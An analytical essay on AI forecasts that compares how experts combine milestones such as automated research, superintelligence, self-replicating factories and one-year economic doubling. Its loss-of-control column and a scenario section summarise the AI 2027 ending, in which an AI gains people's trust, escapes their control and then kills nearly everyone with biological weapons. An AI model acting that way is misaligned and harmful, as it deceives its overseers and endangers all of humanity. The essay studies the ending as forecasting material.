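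The same rule applies to bets. Output that doubles in a year has also grown by at least 15%. Moll and Ho bet against 15% growth in US GDP per person by the end of 2033 at odds that implied a 20% chance. If they think the odds favour them, they must also think a one-year doubling by then is less than 20% likely, and presumably far less.

An estimate for one milestone may be of very little use in predicting a much harder one. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth rises to 15% a year. MacAskill's side would win the bet if GDP per person grew that fast, but that rate is still far short of a one-year doubling.

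Gaps between milestones are harder to combine than probabilities, because the medians of the gaps don't generally add up to the median of the whole sequence. Suppose a forecaster considers three gaps: from automated research to superintelligence, from superintelligence to self-replicating factories, and from those factories to a one-year doubling of the economy. She gives each gap a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting ten. The median for each gap is one year, but if the gaps are independent, the median for the whole sequence is twelve years, not three.

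| Total time | If the gaps are independent | If all three are short or all three are long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 22% | 60% |
| 12 years | 43% | 0% |
| 21 years | 29% | 0% |
| 30 years | 6% | 40% |

If the gaps are independent, the median total is twelve years, four times the three-year sum of their medians. If they rise and fall together, the median total is three years, but there is a 40% chance of thirty. The average total is about fourteen years in both cases.

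Real gaps are probably somewhere in between. Automated researchers that could speed up AI could also work on robots, so people who expect a fast software loop usually expect faster robotics too. For example, Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, reports that he expects superintelligent systems to invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories, much as governments converted factories in wartime.

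But a late start can also shorten the gap that follows. If humanoid production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, total output would reach about 350,000 by the end of 2028 and 100 million during 2036. A superintelligence that arrived in 2036 would have many more robots available. So a forecaster who moves the date of superintelligence eight years later shouldn't automatically move the other milestones by the same amount. It is more useful to ask people how long the gap would last if it began in 2028 and if it began in 2036 than to ask for two dates and subtract.

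### A sector that doubles every year

Even if automated factories double in number every year, the economy may never double in a year.

Suppose a fully automated sector starts out producing 0.1% as much as the rest of the economy. It draws nothing from the rest, whose output stays constant, and prices don't change. Call the output of the rest 1 and the sector's output a. If the sector exactly doubles each year, total output goes from 1 + a to 1 + 2a. Doubling total output would take it to 2 + 2a, so it always falls short by 1. Total output grows by 51% in the eleventh year and by 97% in the sixteenth, but never by 100%.

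A sector that grows slightly faster does eventually bring about a one-year doubling of the economy. If the sector grows by a factor of k each year, the doubling begins when the sector is 1/(k − 2) times as large as the rest of the economy, by the arithmetic Christiano used for AI's output. The second row of the table uses Binder's central rate for factories that run day and night with today's methods, and the third uses a rate within his range for factories designed for machines.

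| Sector's continuous growth rate | Its doubling time | Its size, compared with the rest, when total output starts to double in a year | Years until then, from a start of 0.1% | Years until then, from a start of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 12 months | Never large enough | Never | Never |
| 0.79 | 10.5 months | 4.9 times | 10.8 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 months | 0.4 times | 4.0 | 0.9 |

Cutting the sector's doubling time by six weeks turns "never" into eleven years. Halving it again, roughly, brings the wait down to four.

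The last column is a crude way of allowing for existing industry. Once AI could run steelworks, car factories and power stations, it could use them to make robots and machine tools, so the sector wouldn't have to spend nearly six years growing from 0.1% to 10%. Nearly all of this benefit comes from changing what factories make. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that dismantling the less useful part and reusing it would save a few months at most. People need most of those assets to provide what they consume, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories.

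Even with conversion, growth only narrowly reaches a one-year doubling. In the fastest version of Binder's conversion model, energy production doubles in 2.4 years, then in 1.4, then in 1.1. Growth settles at a rate of 0.71 a year, which means doubling in just under twelve months. If the economy reinvests only half its output, Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months, and a one-year doubling would never come without better technology.

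So factories that copy themselves about once a year neither guarantee a one-year doubling of GDP nor rule it out. A forecaster also has to say whether "about once a year" means ten months or fourteen, how much of the output people will consume, and what will happen to prices. Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it to GDP, because an industrial explosion would upend the prices that any conversion relies on.

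### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In a discussion Patel published on 27 November 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed much more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

Erdil put it slightly more cautiously, saying "maybe that's 10-20% likely" over the next three years. He meant a software-only explosion that packs perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He said this was also his main disagreement with Christiano. Both thought their probabilities weren't hugely different, and that society needs a sensible plan on either estimate. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well may require a global treaty.

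Erdil and Kokotajlo sound much further apart when their forecasts are given as dates. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo's figure implies a median before 2029 for AI that beats experts. If Erdil moved 30 percentage points of probability from after 2040 to before 2029, his median would move about twelve years earlier. Medians can exaggerate a disagreement like this when a forecaster thinks events will go either very fast or rather slowly. The two dates also refer to different events, since full automation presumably includes physical work.

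Erdil's numbers are consistent, but they are spread oddly over time. If an explosion before 2029 would lead to full automation by 2040, he gives about 20% to the next two years and only 30% to the twelve after that. If nothing has happened by 2029, the chance in each later year is about 4%, compared with 10% a year now. This drop makes sense if he thinks the software loop will either take off soon or turn out to be weak. Somebody who expected AI research to speed up steadily would have trouble defending the drop.

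Patel's summary that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year" overstates what Kokotajlo said in the discussion. He called full automation of AI research only slightly more likely than not in 2027, and he was less than certain that progress would then accelerate a lot. If we put those chances at 55% and 70%, and superintelligence requires both, it has at most a 39% chance of arriving in 2027. Kokotajlo could still think 2027 the most likely single year. His estimate of a more than 50% chance of superintelligence before 2029 is easier to reach. If the chance of acceleration stays at 70%, a 75% chance of automation early enough for superintelligence to follow by the end of 2028 would put the total just above 50%.

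*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's earlier median for US growth above 5% as 2055–2060. His median of 2040 for full automation implies that he has since brought that date forward by more than a decade, because full automation would almost certainly push growth above 5% within a few years.

### Seven positions side by side

In the table, ordinary type shows what each person has stated and italics show what seems to follow.

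| | Rapid self-improvement | Industry that needs no people | Loss of control | One-year doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Above 50% before 2029 | A robot economy within months of superintelligence | Probable within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially | *Early 2030s, after people have lost control* |
| Erdil | 10–20% within three years | Median of 2040 for full automation | *Less likely in the near term than Kokotajlo thinks* | *The 2040s, if owners reinvest most of the output* |
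| Cotra | AI that beats experts at every remote job in the early 2030s | More likely than not within ten years | Could come before the factories; no date | *Around 2040, if Binder's build-out times are right* |
| Lee | AI may have the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years | Below 10% within twenty years; median of fifty | Possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything | *The 2070s or later, unless partial automation is enough* |
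| Christiano | One in three for superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | *Some years after superintelligence* | Closer to 10% than to 1% within a year | *After any early loss of control* |
| Binder | Assumes none | No date; physical output doubles about yearly once automation is complete | No forecast for AI taking over | No GDP forecast; the first doubling of physical output takes several years |
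| Kapoor and colleagues | Possible, but may not end in superintelligence | *Slow, because organisations have to adapt* | *Depends on institutions more than on any one advance* | *Not soon, unless progress breaks sharply with the past* |

Christiano and Kokotajlo give similar estimates of when superintelligence will arrive. Christiano's one-in-three chance for this year, if repeated next year, comes to 56% over two years, about what Kokotajlo gives for the period before 2029. Their agreement about dates is quite surprising, because Christiano spent years as the main defender of slow takeoff and Kokotajlo as one of its critics. It doesn't mean they agree about what happens after superintelligence arrives.

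Binder estimates that energy production would first double four to five years after full automation, but he doesn't predict when full automation will happen. He says nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption matter little by comparison. His estimate can therefore be added to anyone's date for full automation. Energy production would double by about 2033 if Kokotajlo is right that superintelligence arrives in 2028 and robots follow within months, by 2045 on Erdil's median, and by about 2081 on Lee's. Nearly all the disagreement about the economy comes from the date of automation, so predictions of growth in the 2030s depend mostly on when robots arrive.

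That sum is more compatible with Kokotajlo's forecast than it may look. In Binder's model it takes about four years to build 20 million robots, and he cites an Epoch AI estimate that makers could plausibly produce 5–15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. At that pace, a robot economy could exist on a small scale "within months", but it could not replace the world's manual workers that soon unless superintelligence found much faster ways to build robots.

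Cotra's dates are consistent with each other. She allows one to two years between AI that beats every expert and machines that do all the work of making more AI. If the first arrives in the early 2030s, the second would follow in roughly 2032 to 2035, and she forecasts self-sufficiency by 2036. The extra year or more is sensible because robotics delays could be much longer than any time saved.

Binder warns about a different loss of control, in which people lose power to their own rulers. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If machines provide the revenue and do the fighting, a government could ignore its people, as some states that live on oil money already do. This danger requires automated industry, so Lee's low odds for self-sufficient AI are a good reason to worry less about it in the next twenty years. They give no reason to worry less about an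 AI that governs through human workers.

Kapoor and colleagues are the hardest to compare with the others because they give no probabilities. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan says their view of AI holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. Someone could accept both statements and also accept Erdil's 20%. Kokotajlo's view conflicts more directly with the second statement. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports that he expects a wave of mass unemployment to begin between 2028 and 2030, around the time he expects superintelligence. Narayanan and Kokotajlo therefore disagree partly about how long employers will take to reorganise around AI that can do a job.

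### Two scenarios in opposite orders

The AI Futures Project has written two detailed scenarios, and they put the milestones in nearly opposite orders.

In one ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in 2027, and people trust the AI a little more with each week that passes without treachery. In 2030 the AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in the middle of the year. People have lost control of the AI well before the factories or the attack are visible.

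By the rule about requirements, AI in this story has to be self-sufficient by mid-2030, about two and a half years after superintelligence. In Binder's conversion model, that is barely enough time for energy production to double once, even without construction delays. Growth would have to be much faster in the final three months, when even a tenfold expansion of industry would mean doubling about every four weeks. That is near the limit Binder calculates for energy production with thin plastic solar panels, which nobody yet makes on a large scale. The ending therefore depends on superintelligence inventing and deploying new ways to make things within a couple of years.

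AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader quotes a footnote in which world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite agreed limits on AI progress and robot production. (The footnote's wording is "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader spotted as a mistake.) That growth is equivalent to doubling every 16 months on average. If growth starts slowly and speeds up, the economy would probably double within a single year at some point in the decade. The industrial explosion and probably the one-year doubling therefore come before superintelligence, and people are meant to stay in charge throughout.

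The growth figure looks too high for the methods we have. Binder's fastest conversion, continued at its final rate, would multiply energy production by about 300 in ten years, but only by about 16 with half a year of construction delay and half of output going to consumption. The scenario also has the average person becoming 200 times richer, helped by a dividend paid to every citizen, which doesn't fit well with reinvesting almost everything. The plan therefore needs AI that greatly improves production technology but isn't yet superintelligent. That may be possible, but anyone reassured by the slow arrival of superintelligence may be overlooking how much has to happen first.

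Neither scenario is a median forecast. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that at each point in *AI 2027*, the team wrote what it thought was most likely to happen next. A story built that way can be improbable as a whole. For example, five steps that are each 60% likely have an 8% chance of all happening. Such a story also tends to place events early. In the table of three gaps, one year was the most likely length for every gap, but only 22% of futures took three years in total when the gaps were independent. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

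### How far track records should move us

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

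| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's score for AI on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters' length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters' combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
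| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI researchers' median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd puts overall progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. Other forecasters did better in an earlier scoring. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, and fairly close on most other tests. The big misses came mostly in 2026, so forecasters who did well on 2025 didn't necessarily anticipate what followed.

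These results are a good reason to take early dates for AI's abilities more seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe that self-replicating factories will come quickly. Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He says people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. This is a weaker objection to the people in the table of positions, since none of their forecasts requires the economy to look different by 2026. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so getting that right doesn't show who understands the economy best.

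Suppose you start with a 50% chance that AI research will speed up sharply by 2030, and a 30% chance that, if it does, self-copying factories will follow within five years. The chance of both is 15%. You then decide that the record of the past 18 months was twice as likely if the speed-up is coming as if it isn't, which raises your 50% to 67%. That record contains almost nothing about factories, so the 30% should hardly move, and the chance of both rises only to 20%. It could rise a little more if you think that whatever made people underestimate software also makes them underestimate robots.

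The same separation applies to the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed. They gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance, which Todd's results suggest was too low. But doubling it to 28% would add only about 0.1 percentage points to their growth forecast, because they expected growth of 3.3% even in the rapid scenario. They would have to change their minds about how powerful AI affects an economy to forecast explosive growth, and nobody has been able to check their accuracy on that question.

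How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is judged. In January 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that Kokotajlo's team had moved its date for superintelligence back to 2034, and quoted him saying that things were going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. By November he thought superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive before 2029. A reader who judged him too hasty in January would have thought by November that the January correction was the mistake.

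Physical forecasts need separate tests. Erdil has offered one by predicting that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much, so success wouldn't favour his forecast over Erdil's, but it would be some evidence against Lee's figure of fifty years. That evidence would be stronger if the robots were still doing these jobs a year later without needing a new set of motors.
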